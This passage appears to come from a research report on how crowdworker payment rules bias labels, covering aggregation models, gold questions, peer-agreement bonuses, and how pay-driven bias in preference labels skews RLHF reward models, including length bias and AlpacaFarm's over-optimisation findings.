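Suppose five workers each find 93% of cracks but also mark 49% of sound walls, on a job where half the walls are cracked. A mark from one of them multiplies the odds of a crack by 0.93/0.49, or about 1.9. A blank multiplies the odds by 0.07/0.51, or about 0.14, so it is much stronger evidence than a mark. If three workers mark a wall and two don't, the probability of a crack is about 11%, and the model labels the wall sound despite the majority. With four marks and one blank, the probability is about 64%.

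The next round of step 2 uses these probabilities as fractions of a wall. A wall with a 64% chance of being cracked counts as 0.36 of a sound wall, so a worker's new false-alarm rate is

(sum of P(sound) over the walls she marked) / (sum of P(sound) over all the walls she labelled)

At the end, the requester has a probability for every wall and a separate pair of error rates for every worker.

The method often beats voting on real data. Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce a comparison on three sets of two-way labels from MTurk workers:

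| Dataset | Items | Workers | Errors with majority vote | Errors with Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Retrieval Conference | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Recognizing Textual Entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

These figures combine both directions of error, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting a bias.

The model assumes that once we know whether a wall is cracked, one worker's mistake tells us nothing about another's. If all five workers wrongly mark a stained wall as cracked, the model treats their marks as five separate pieces of evidence and assigns a near-certain probability that the wall is cracked. It then counts their false marks as correct and so overestimates the workers' accuracy.

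Some extensions relax this assumption by giving each item its own difficulty. Others sort workers into groups whose members tend to make the same mistakes, and Ibrahim and colleagues show that this improves accuracy in a simulation. But only workers outside a group can outvote it, and a payment rule usually applies to everyone on the job. If every worker mistakes a stain for a crack, the stain gets the same labels as a real crack, and no calculation using only the labels can distinguish them.

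The model also fits the labels equally well if "cracked" and "sound" are swapped throughout, along with everyone's error rates. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, analysts can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that each worker is more likely to give the right label than any wrong one, whatever the true label is. Workers who mark 60% of sound walls as cracked break that assumption. A starting guess based on their majority vote would also be wrong about most of the sound walls.

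### What the gold questions have to contain

Gold questions can help resolve this. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even a few known labels can improve estimates of workers' error rates. But to measure over-reporting, requesters must include some sound walls in the gold set, because a worker who marks every wall as cracked gets a perfect score if all the gold walls are cracked. Requesters can easily leave out sound walls, since they naturally collect good examples of what they are looking for. Under per-task pay, the risk is instead that workers skip cracks, which only cracked gold walls can reveal.

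The sound gold walls must also include stained ones, in about the same proportion as in the rest of the job. In the example with 60 plain walls and 20 stained ones, a gold set with only plain walls would give a false-alarm rate of 10%, when the true rate is 30%.

Measuring one worker's bias takes many gold questions. If a worker marks 49% of sound walls, a test on 20 of them will typically give a figure between 27% and 71%. With 100, the range is still about 39% to 59%. A requester who mainly wants to know how the payment rule affects the whole crowd can pool everyone's answers to get a much more precise average.

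### Quotas and higher pay

The simplest way to avoid rewarding extra marks is not to pay per mark. In the star experiment, the workers paid for their time had the best precision. Requesters who still want to pay for output have tried restructuring the payments.

The effect of a quota on bias depends on what the quota counts. Suppose a job pays 50 cents for every 25 marks. The average is still 2 cents a mark, but a worker who has made 20 marks and wants to stop soon will earn 50 cents for the next five, or 10 cents each. In the earlier example, 4 cents a mark was enough to make marking every wall the best choice. Once she reaches 25, another mark earns her nothing unless she completes another 25. A quota of marks therefore concentrates over-reporting just before each payment.

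If the bundle consists of finished images, the worker earns nothing for each mark, as under ordinary per-task pay. She still has a reason to skip features and an extra reason to hurry through the last few images. Neither kind of quota removes the incentive that causes the bias. A requester could detect the distortion by checking whether precision or recall changes as workers approach the end of a bundle.

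Raising the rate is another option. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that workers who earned more completed more tasks but did not do them better. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* contradicts this with a proofreading experiment that randomly assigned 1,000 MTurk workers to different payments. Each worker proofread an article of 500 to 700 words into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Workers who received an unconditional $1 on top of the $0.50 base payment found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who received only the base payment.

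The researchers attribute the improvement to workers' fear of having their work rejected, since a worker with $1.50 at stake has more to lose from careless work. They tested this by telling half the workers that finding one typo would guarantee their base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos. This is good evidence that workers treat even a flat payment as partly dependent on quality. The experiment doesn't show whether the same fear makes them report typos that aren't there, because the researchers counted only real ones.

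### Bonuses for accuracy

A third group of proofreaders could earn the extra $1 only by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. This group also found 1.3 more typos than people with no bonus. Because many missed the target, the requester paid an average of $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

In a follow-up with 585 people, the improvement was similar with targets of 25% (1.1 more typos found, though this could plausibly be due to chance) and 75% (1.2 more). A target of 100% did not clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up. A bonus of 5 cents made little or no difference, and each additional dollar of bonus was associated with an average of 1.4 more typos found.

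The bonus worked on two of the four tasks in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*:

| Task | What earned the $1 bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Finding 75% of the typos others found | 1.3 more typos |
| Comparing pairs of images | Judging 80% of the pairs correctly | More correct answers than under any other payment |
| Copying out handwriting | Getting 90% of the words right | No significant difference |
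| Transcribing accented speech | Getting 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right | No significant difference |

The researchers explain the pattern by whether extra effort improves the work. Among workers with no bonus, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in one task and 0.17 more image pairs judged correctly in another. Time made no significant difference in the other two tasks. Workers copying handwriting were already 95.2% accurate, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech were only 75.4% accurate, but apparently couldn't make out the accents however hard they listened. Requesters can check whether effort matters for their task by first running a small pilot at a flat rate and plotting accuracy against time. Extra time would probably help workers find faint features, since hurried workers in the star experiment missed more of them.

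More effort does not necessarily reduce bias. The proofreading bonus rewarded workers for finding typos but did not penalize them for reporting correct words as mistakes. A similar bonus for inspecting walls would raise the value of a hit without changing the value of a false alarm. If it adds 2 cents to each hit, the worker's threshold falls from 1 to 4/6. With a d′ of 1.5, she then finds 85% of the cracks instead of 77%, but her false-alarm rate rises from 23% to 32%. A requester who counted only the cracks found would miss the increase in false alarms.

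The bonus for comparing images is safer, because a worker loses the same amount for wrongly calling a pair identical as for wrongly calling it different. If a job also paid per mark, this kind of bonus would reduce over-reporting but not eliminate it, for the same reason as the checks in the earlier example. None of these four tasks paid per mark, so the experiments can't show how large the reduction would be.

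### Paying workers to agree

When known answers are too expensive or don't exist, requesters can compare workers' answers with each other. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier experiments with this idea. In one, Huang and Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words, and paid a bonus when a worker's count matched that of a randomly chosen peer. This improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the correct answer did.

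Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes on a job classifying a website's content. According to *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, the schemes differed little in the quality of work they produced. Four tied pay to performance by rewarding good answers or punishing bad ones, with answers judged against either the truth or other workers' answers. Only the punishment for disagreeing with other workers produced results significantly different from the control group's. The other three may have had so little effect because only 3 cents was at stake, on top of a 30-cent base.

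Faltings and colleagues report that Shaw and colleagues thought agreement worked because people who consider what others would say approach the task more objectively. That is plausible when the most obvious guess is right, but when it is wrong, paying for agreement rewards people for guessing what others will say. For example, if everyone knows that most walls are sound, a worker who sees a faint crack may expect the next person to miss it, and she then earns more by calling the wall sound. In an online game that gave players points for putting the same label on an image, players could score by typing very common words, so the designers banned the most common ones.

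Paying workers for agreeing with each other also rewards a bias that the payment causes. If 90% of workers mark a certain stain as a crack, a worker who correctly leaves it unmarked will usually lose her bonus, even though her label was the requester's only evidence that something was wrong.

### Paying more for surprising agreement

The Peer Truth Serum, which Faltings and colleagues developed, pays more when two workers agree on an unusual answer. If a worker's answer *a* matches that of a randomly chosen peer, her bonus is

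c / R(a)

and otherwise it is zero. R(a) is the share of earlier answers, on similar tasks, that were *a*, and c is a constant that sets the overall size of the payments.

Suppose workers have called 20% of earlier walls cracked and 80% sound. Agreeing with a peer on "cracked" then pays c/0.2, or 5c, and agreeing on "sound" pays c/0.8, or 1.25c. A worker who doesn't look at the wall expects a peer to say "cracked" 20% of the time and "sound" 80% of the time. Her expected pay is 0.2 × 5c = c if she answers "cracked" and 0.8 × 1.25c = c if she answers "sound", so she has no reason to prefer either answer.

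If she looks and sees a faint crack, she may now think there is a 40% chance that her peer will call the wall cracked. A fixed bonus for agreement would still favour "sound", which has a 60% chance of matching. Under the Peer Truth Serum, "cracked" pays 0.4 × 5c = 2c on average and "sound" only 0.6 × 1.25c = 0.75c, so she does best by reporting what she saw. Her expected payment for an answer depends on how much its probability has risen since before she looked, and the probability of "cracked" has doubled.

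Faltings and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no worker gains by lying or skipping the work if everyone else is honest. The proof requires that workers' expectations before looking match the published shares, that seeing an answer raises its probability by a larger proportion than any other answer's, and that the bonus is large enough to pay for the effort.

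To test the idea, the researchers gave MTurk workers a photograph of a crowd and asked how many cameras, camcorders, pairs of binoculars and phones were visible. The correct count was 34. They told some workers that earlier images had contained an average of 60 devices, to pull everyone's answers in the same direction. The payment rules were:

- No bonus: a flat 5 cents.
- Vague bonus: 1 cent, plus 4 cents for "a reasonable count".
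- Agreement: 1 cent, plus 4 cents for coming within one of another worker's count.
- Peer Truth Serum: 1 cent, plus a bonus for coming within one of another worker's count. The bonus was 1 cent if the answer was close to the current average and 6 cents if it wasn't.

They also tried the Bayesian Truth Serum, an older scheme in which workers have to predict other people's answers as well as give their own.

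The table shows how far each group's average count was from 34.

| Payment rule | No hint | Told that 60 was typical |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Vague bonus | 2.25 | 6.66 |
| Agreement | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| Peer Truth Serum | – | 0.80 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 |

The misleading hint made the average count much worse when workers received a flat payment with no bonus. The Peer Truth Serum almost eliminated the hint's effect, and it was the only rule that improved significantly on the flat payment. Paying for agreement had worked best without the hint, but with the hint it recovered only about half of the accuracy lost under the flat payment. The Bayesian Truth Serum did worst, apparently because it confused people. More than a quarter of the workers under it found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other rules.

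The improvement from 5.63 to 0.80 probably overstates the payment rule's effect. The researchers worried that the flat 5 cents might have attracted different workers from the advertised 1 cent, so they also ran the job for a flat 1 cent with no bonus. The error with the misleading hint was then 2.84, so more than half of the apparent improvement occurred without the Peer Truth Serum. Faltings and colleagues don't think workers chose tasks by the advertised payment, but then they have no explanation for why a smaller flat payment would halve the error.

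The researchers also released each version of the job in two batches, one in the morning and one in the evening, instead of assigning workers at random, so different people may have been online for different batches. They measured the error of the group's average, which could be small even if individual counts were far off, as long as the high and low counts cancelled out.

The simplified rule may also have worked as a hint. Workers learned that an answer far from the average could earn six times as much as one close to it, which might have made them suspect that 60 was wrong. The researchers could set the payments this way because they had introduced the bias themselves. When they instead told workers the correct figure, 34, the error was 2.17 under the same rule and 2.94 under the flat payment of 5 cents. That difference could easily be due to chance, but rewarding unusual answers did not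 noticeably make workers less accurate.

A bias caused by pay is harder to correct than one caused by a misleading hint. The Peer Truth Serum offsets a shared expectation about which answers are common, but not a shared mistake about a particular item. In the example of 100 walls, 20 are stained. If workers mark 43% of all the walls, a worker looking at a stained wall expects 90% of her peers to mark it. Marking it is worth about 0.9c/0.43, or 2.1c, and correctly leaving it unmarked is worth about 0.1c/0.57, or 0.18c. She can therefore expect to earn about twelve times as much by repeating the mistake.

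This payment rule could even encourage over-reporting. Faltings and colleagues acknowledge that workers could earn more if they all gave one of the least likely answers. If cracks make up 20% of earlier labels, workers who agree to call every wall cracked earn 5c each time. Crowd workers usually can't coordinate, but the researchers concede that workers might when one answer is obviously the rarest, as "cracked" is here. They cite another experiment in which MTurk workers learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, though it was a repeated game that took little effort. They propose calculating the shares from a group of similar tasks and keeping them secret, so that workers can't tell which answer to agree on.

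### Checking a sample of the work

Companies that buy labels for chatbots can't check every label, so they need to know how much checking is enough to keep annotators honest. Two theoretical papers from 2025 treat this as a contract problem. The company announces how it will check the work and what it will pay, and the annotator then decides how hard to work, which the company can't observe directly.

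*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes effort as the share of items that an annotator considers properly. It assumes that she flips a coin for the rest, that each extra bit of effort is at least as tiring as the last, and that she dislikes uncertain pay. The company can compare a sample of her labels with an expert's, or show her some items twice to see whether her answers match.

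Comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's takes many checks, because two careful people often prefer different answers. Using four existing sets of preference labels, the researchers calculated how many checks would reliably separate fully committed annotators from those who sometimes guess. Three of the sets required between 100 and 500 checks. If an annotator produces only 1,000 labels a week, it might make as much sense for a company to pay the expert to do the labelling. Giving the same annotator an item more than once avoids differences in taste, and it usually needed fewer checks in the researchers' calculations.

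The payment rule also matters. A company would do best if it could see effort directly and pay for it. The researchers prove that an all-or-nothing bonus falls short of this ideal, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. When pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If these formulas held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the shortfall by about 58% under the all-or-nothing bonus and by 75% under the steadily rising payment. Additional checks help the all-or-nothing bonus less than a statistician might expect because an annotator who is almost certain to get it can reduce her effort until she is only just likely enough to pass.

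Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the analysis to gold questions and more general ways of estimating effort. They conclude that a good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the other questions in the job. They also ran a test on the recruitment site Prolific, where 90 people each chose the safer of two chatbot responses to nine prompts, two of which were gold. Each person earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both gold questions right.

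Half the annotators saw ordinary gold questions with clear answers, and the other half saw the same questions with an instruction to pick a particular response. The table shows the annotators' accuracy on the other seven questions.

| Type of gold question | Got both right | Got at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary questions were somewhat better at identifying careful annotators, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. But the experiment only compared questions for checking annotators' work. Everyone had the same bonus offer, so the results can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

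The main weakness of these models in dealing with pay-driven bias is that they treat errors as random guesses. Random guesses add noise, which more labels will average out, but the models don't account for an annotator who pays attention and still leans one way. A worker who marks every wall as cracked will give the same answer every time she sees a repeated wall, so she gets a perfect score on the consistency check.

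Gold questions with clear answers can miss the bias too. If earning 2 cents a mark lowers a worker's threshold to 1/3, her false-alarm rate on very easy walls (d′ = 4) rises only from about 2% to 4%. A few dozen gold questions would rarely detect that increase. On very faint cases, the same threshold leads her to mark nearly everything.

Liu, Cai and colleagues have a good reason for wanting clear answers, because paying people according to questions on which careful annotators disagree would be arbitrary. But a question can be hard and still have a definite answer. The astronomers knew exactly where they had inserted dips into the star data, even though some were no deeper than the noise. A requester can do the same with cracks by adding a faint one to a photograph of an undamaged wall.

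A requester can use hard gold questions to offset the effect of per-annotation pay directly, but the penalties also reduce honest workers' earnings. In the earlier example, each false mark had to cost the worker an average of 4 cents to cancel the effect of earning 2 cents a mark. If one wall in ten is gold, the requester can detect only a tenth of the false marks, so the penalty for each detected one must be 40 cents. An unbiased worker with a d′ of 1.5 still marks about 23% of sound walls as cracked. Over 100 walls, half of them cracked, she would earn about $1 for her marks and lose about 45 cents in penalties. The requester would need to raise the base payment to compensate her, and some careful workers might still leave because a few mistakes on gold questions could cancel most of their earnings.

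## What does pay-driven bias do to preference labels and reward models?

People who judge a chatbot's work may mark the errors in one answer or choose the better of two. Marking errors is much like marking cracks, so the findings on feature marking apply fairly directly. The effect of pay is harder to predict when workers choose between two answers, because they have nothing to mark. No published experiment appears to have varied the payment rule for preference labels, so any claim about how pay biases them is an inference from other tasks.

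### Marking errors in an answer

Paying annotators for each error they report in an AI answer should lead them to call a statement wrong on less evidence, just as paying people per mark in the star experiment made them more willing to report dips.

Errors are rare in good answers, so an annotator who becomes slightly readier to flag statements can add many false reports. Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 1,000 statements, of which 50 are wrong. An annotator on a flat fee catches 30 of the wrong statements and flags 3% of the sound ones, or about 29. Payment per error makes her readier to object, and she now flags 6% of the sound statements, or 57. If her skill hasn't changed, she also catches about 36 of the wrong ones. Her precision, the share of her flags that are correct, falls from 51% to 39%.

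The closest experiment to this kind of work is by Beck and colleagues, in which people checked emissions figures that the participants believed an AI had extracted. It tested the opposite incentive. Everyone received the same flat pay, but people flagged fewer figures when they had to type a correction for each error. So if a developer pays a flat sum per answer and asks for a written explanation of every error, annotators will probably let some errors pass.

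In that experiment, some correct figures drew more false alarms than others. Just 21% of participants accepted one that only someone who knew two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity could recognize as correct. If annotators of chatbot answers behave similarly, their false reports will cluster on true statements that look odd to a non-specialist. A model trained on those reports could learn to avoid such statements, and paying annotators per error would give them more reason to report these statements.

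Pay is only one influence on how readily people report errors. Among participants surveyed a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI flagged more figures, both rightly and wrongly, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, so other differences between participants may have contributed. But a developer who changes the pay and attracts a different crowd may see the number of reported errors change simply because the new workers are more or less sceptical of AI.

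### Choosing between two answers

Under per-task pay, an annotator earns a fixed sum for each comparison, whichever answer she picks, so she earns more per hour by working faster. In the star experiment, workers paid per task hurried and missed more dips.

It is less clear how a hurried annotator chooses between two pieces of text. She might guess at random, or she might go by what she can see without reading closely, such as which answer is longer or has a tidy list. Nobody seems to have measured which of these piece-rate pay encourages.

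| Task and payment | What experiments have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, paid per error | People paid per dip marked more dips and had lower precision | Annotators will report errors that aren't there |
| Checking answers for a flat sum, with a correction for each error | People who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures, rightly or wrongly | Annotators will let some errors in chatbot answers pass |
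| Choosing between answers, paid per comparison | People paid per graph worked fastest and had the lowest recall | Annotators will guess more, or rely more on length and formatting |

For a reward model, the difference between guessing and relying on length is large.

### What the reward model learns

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a reward, r, and says that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

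P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the gap is zero, the chance is 50%. If A is worse by 0.5, the chance is 38%. Training adjusts the rewards until the model's predicted chances match people's choices as closely as possible. With enough labels on one pair, the fitted gap is

ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

The formula already allows for disagreement, since 38% of people prefer the worse answer even when nothing has gone wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind this, that disagreement is noise around a fixed underlying preference.

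Random errors do fit that assumption fairly well. Suppose annotators give the opposite of their real preference on a share ε of comparisons, regardless of what the answers contain. If p is the chance that they would have preferred A, the chance that the label favours A becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If ε is below one half, (1 − 2ε) is positive, so p′ is on the same side of 50% as p. The better answer still wins most comparisons, but by a smaller margin. An annotator who guesses on 40% of pairs gets half of those right by chance, so her guessing has the same effect as flipping 20% of her labels.

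Now suppose that annotators lean towards some surface feature, f, such as length. The lean is worth b units of reward for each unit of the feature. They then choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−[(r_A − r_B) + b(f_A − f_B)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r + b·f in place of r, so a reward model trained on the labels will learn r + b·f. It may also add a constant to every answer's reward, which has no effect because only differences between rewards matter. More labels make the estimate of r + b·f more precise but don't remove the b·f term.

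The table shows the effects of two kinds of annotator error when a long answer, A, is truly worse than a short one, B, by 0.5. In the first case, annotators flip 20% of their labels at random. In the second, they are biased towards the long answer by 1.

| Labels | Share preferring the worse answer | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 38% | −0.5 |
| 20% flipped at random | 43% | −0.3 |
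| Lean worth +1 towards the long answer | 62% | +0.5 |

With 101 labels on this pair, the majority picks the worse answer less than 1% of the time if the labels are undistorted and about 7% of the time with the random flips. Collecting roughly three times as many labels makes up for the flips. With the lean, the majority picks the worse answer more than 99% of the time, and extra labels raise that rate further.

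Developers rarely collect close to 101 labels on one pair. A reward model learns from many pairs, which helps average out random flips. But a bias towards longer responses skews labels in the same direction across thousands of pairs, so the model can easily learn it.

Training a chatbot against the fitted reward exposes the problem. A change that adds one unit of the feature raises the score as long as it lowers real quality by less than b units. If b is 1, padding an answer by one unit raises its score even when the padding makes the answer 0.9 units worse.

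Whether an annotator's habit becomes noise or bias depends partly on whether it is related to anything in the reward model's input. If an annotator always clicks the answer on the left but the software shuffles the order, her labels are effectively random with respect to what the answers contain. Shuffling doesn't randomize the labels of an annotator who chooses answers by length, because an answer has the same length in either position.

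### What AlpacaFarm found

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected both human and simulated preferences for *AlpacaFarm*, which gives some evidence on noise and length. Their study is also a well-documented example of per-task pay for preference labels. They hired MTurk workers to compare pairs of answers, aiming to pay about $15 an hour. They estimated that a pair would usually take no more than a minute, so they paid $0.25 a pair, in batches of 15 for $3.75.

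Applicants first did a qualification round that paid $6 for 24 pairs and $0.50 for two minutes of reading the guidelines. Of 34 applicants, the researchers kept the 16 who agreed with them most often. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This kind of screening removes people who guess, but it can't correct a preference that the researchers share. If the researchers liked long answers, it would favour applicants who did too.

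The median annotator earned $21 an hour, which works out to about 43 seconds a pair. Annotators worked faster than the researchers had allowed for, but that doesn't mean they were careless. The model's answers averaged 278 characters, or perhaps 50 words, so most people could read both in under half a minute, though checking whether they were true would have taken longer.

Annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. When only one answer contained a list, they preferred it 69% of the time. If longer answers were no better on average, the 62% figure would correspond to a bias toward longer answers of about 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry model. But longer answers may well have been more helpful, and the choices alone can't separate a reasonable preference from a shortcut. Everyone earned the same rate per pair, so the figures also can't show whether pay affected the choices.

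The preference for length carried over into the systems built on the labels. When Dubois and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, the average length rose from 278 to 570 characters. Length may have distorted their evaluation too. Human judges ranked a small model trained on human preferences slightly above ChatGPT, and the researchers think this was probably because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters.

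The noise results come from the simulation, in which the researchers had language models play 13 annotators. They then replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, which flipped 25% of all the labels. A crowd that guessed on half of the pairs would produce the same noise.

These flips did harm in practice, even though the derivation predicts that they leave the order of the answers unchanged. The researchers trained reward models on the labels and used them to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. Without flips, the chosen answers kept improving, according to simulated judges. With 25% of labels flipped, the answers improved for a while and then got worse, and flipping 35% had a similar effect. The decline didn't appear at 17.5%.

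Dubois and colleagues call this over-optimisation, and they saw it with the human labels as well. This doesn't contradict the derivation, which assumes unlimited labels. A reward model trained on about 10,000 pairs makes mistakes, and noisier labels lead to more of them. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is likely to be one whose score is much too high.

A chatbot trained on the noisy simulated labels beat a reference model in 43% of human comparisons, no better than its 44% before that training. One trained on steadier labels from a single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%. The noisy labels also came from a more varied set of simulated annotators, so noise may not explain the whole gap. Still, haste can do harm even when it only adds noise. More labels or more careful ones can repair that damage, but bias remains however many labels the same crowd adds.

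### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer who suspects careless work might discard people who contradict themselves, but this choice isn't neutral. As noted earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues found that it flips many majority verdicts on harm. They looked for cases in which the same person had scored near-identical material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, 20% of the comparable pairs met that definition. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, 36% of the pairs met it, but some of those prompts differed in meaning and deserved different scores. Among the pairs with the same meaning, 29% had ratings more than 15 points apart.

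In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful by 13.2 points on average. Filtering for consistency therefore also selects for harsher ratings, whereas if inconsistency were plain noise, removing the less consistent half would have left the average little changed. The scale may account for part of this, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

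Ghafouri and colleagues did not study pay. They argue that the inconsistencies were not mainly due to inattention, because they remained among people who had passed attention checks. Demographic, psychological and behavioural measures were poor predictors of who would be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators produces a better reward model.

A developer can't assume that filtering workers will undo the effects of hurried work. Filtering would probably remove some people who guess, but it would keep anyone who reliably picks the longer answer, and it might shift the labels in an unintended direction.

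### How feedback work pays now

Much of the work now nominally pays by the hour. Mercor says the AI training jobs it fills pay an average of $105 an hour and generalists who review AI output get $50, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Its contractors must install time-tracking software, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The Alphabet Workers Union published an employee-run survey at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate Google's AI. It found that generalists who had not been promoted earned $16.00 to $19.57 an hour and "super raters" earned $20 to $30.

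Pay varies widely by country and skill. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

But an hourly rate often comes with a time limit for each task, and the limit changes the incentive:

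- Workers on Outlier had 20 minutes for a task at $20 an hour, and going over the limit halved their pay, according to Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte*, a report on complaints against Scale AI.
- A former Scale AI employee alleges in a lawsuit that the company pays nothing for time beyond a task's allotment, as Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports. The company says it works to ensure that contributors are paid fairly.
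- A lawsuit against Surge AI alleges that near-impossible time limits led to docked pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025).
- Some Outlier job advertisements warn that lower rates may apply in "project overtime phases", as AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* points out.

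If a task pays $20 an hour for up to 20 minutes and nothing after that, an annotator who finishes an easy comparison in five minutes could earn more by taking longer. But an annotator who is 20 minutes into a hard comparison earns nothing more by continuing, just as if she were paid per task. So the limit encourages haste on long and difficult comparisons, where annotators are most tempted to use length and formatting as shortcuts.

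A shorter time limit also reduces the time for checking more than the time for reading. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a Google rater whose time limit fell from 30 to 15 minutes per task, with answers of about 500 words. If she had two such answers to compare, reading them once at 250 words a minute would take four minutes. The time left to check facts and decide would fall from 26 minutes to 11.

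Some feedback work still pays by the piece. World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺* describes a biology professor in Texas who rated AI answers on piece-rate projects that took far longer than she expected. Some projects paid contractors only after a supervisor approved the work. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, describes crowdwork platforms that pay per task and only if the client is satisfied. Annotators paid this way have the same reason to fear rejection as MTurk workers did, and they may choose the answer they expect the reviewer to like.

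Outlier has also offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to a researcher who had interviewed its workers and was quoted in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Someone who worked 12 of those hours would have under four minutes per task, and would lose the whole bonus by stopping at 199. Scale AI rejected the privacy complaints behind that story as unfounded and said that contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

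These accounts show that "paid by the hour" may describe quite different incentives. They come mostly from lawsuits, campaigners and unhappy workers, so they can't establish how common each arrangement is.

Companies that sell feedback disagree about which pay rule is best. Mercor recommends hourly pay in its guide for AI developers, arguing that per-task pay leads annotators to rush, do the minimum that avoids discipline, and skip hard tasks for easy ones. The experiments described so far offer little evidence about skipping, because workers mostly had little choice of items. If annotators avoid hard prompts, the reward model is trained on few labels where they are most needed, even if every label is honest.

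Mercor has a financial interest in hourly pay, though. It charges clients a percentage of what annotators earn, so it makes more money when a job takes more hours, and its guide offers no data. Another vendor, micro1, also recommends hourly pay, but notes that AI developers often pay the vendor per task while the vendor pays annotators by the hour. Such a vendor keeps more of the fee when its annotators work faster, so the hourly wage may not protect them from pressure to rush. *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, from the vendor Pareto, claims that expert labellers prefer pay per task. Even if they do, their preference doesn't show which pay rule produces better labels.

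### Advice for collecting feedback

The best-supported advice is not to pay per error found. When an AI answer is mostly correct, there are many more chances to make a false report than a true one, and the star experiment found over-reporting even though nobody fully exploited the payment rule. Paying for time is the safer default, since it gave the best precision in that experiment, but it cost the most per graph. A strict time limit on each task would remove much of the benefit. A developer who needs a limit could base it on answer length and let annotators ask for more time.

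Paying for checked accuracy is an alternative where effort improves the work, as it did for proofreading. The check has to count errors that workers wrongly report as well as those they miss, and it has to use questions with clear answers, which many preference comparisons don't have. A bonus may also have no effect, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

Gold questions for error marking should include some answers with no errors. The errors in the rest should vary in difficulty, because people's success depends heavily on the kind of error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Gold questions containing only typing mistakes would have overstated how well participants caught errors overall.

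A developer can measure bias towards longer answers in comparison labels by padding a copy of an answer with repetition and asking annotators to choose between the copy and the original. A careful annotator has no reason to favour the padded copy, because the repetition adds nothing. If annotators chose the padded copy in 62% of 200 such comparisons, the true rate would probably lie between 55% and 69%. That would be enough to show that a bias exists, but not to measure its size precisely.

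Annotators should also be able to call a tie. Dubois and colleagues found that some of their pairs differed only in punctuation. They told annotators to use "slightly better" for marginal differences, and about 18% of the labels did, but they trained their models on these labels as they did on any others. When two answers are equally good, a forced choice can reflect only noise or bias. If a bias toward longer answers is worth +1, 73% of annotators would pick the longer one, and training would treat this as evidence of quality.

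Ties can create their own bias if they are the quickest way to finish. If annotators had to explain their choice of a winner but not a tie, those on per-task pay would have a reason to call too many ties, much as survey respondents say "no" to avoid further questions. Tasks should require an explanation for every judgment or for none.

Developers should record how long each comparison took and how the annotator was paid. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the preference datasets available to researchers typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, and may not reliably identify the annotator. Researchers can't look for an effect of pay in such data. Time on the whole task had almost no correlation with accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so time per comparison is more useful for comparing groups under different payment rules than for identifying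 inaccurate annotators. The record should include any time limit, overtime rate or bonus, because an hourly rate such as "$20 an hour" omits most of the relevant details.

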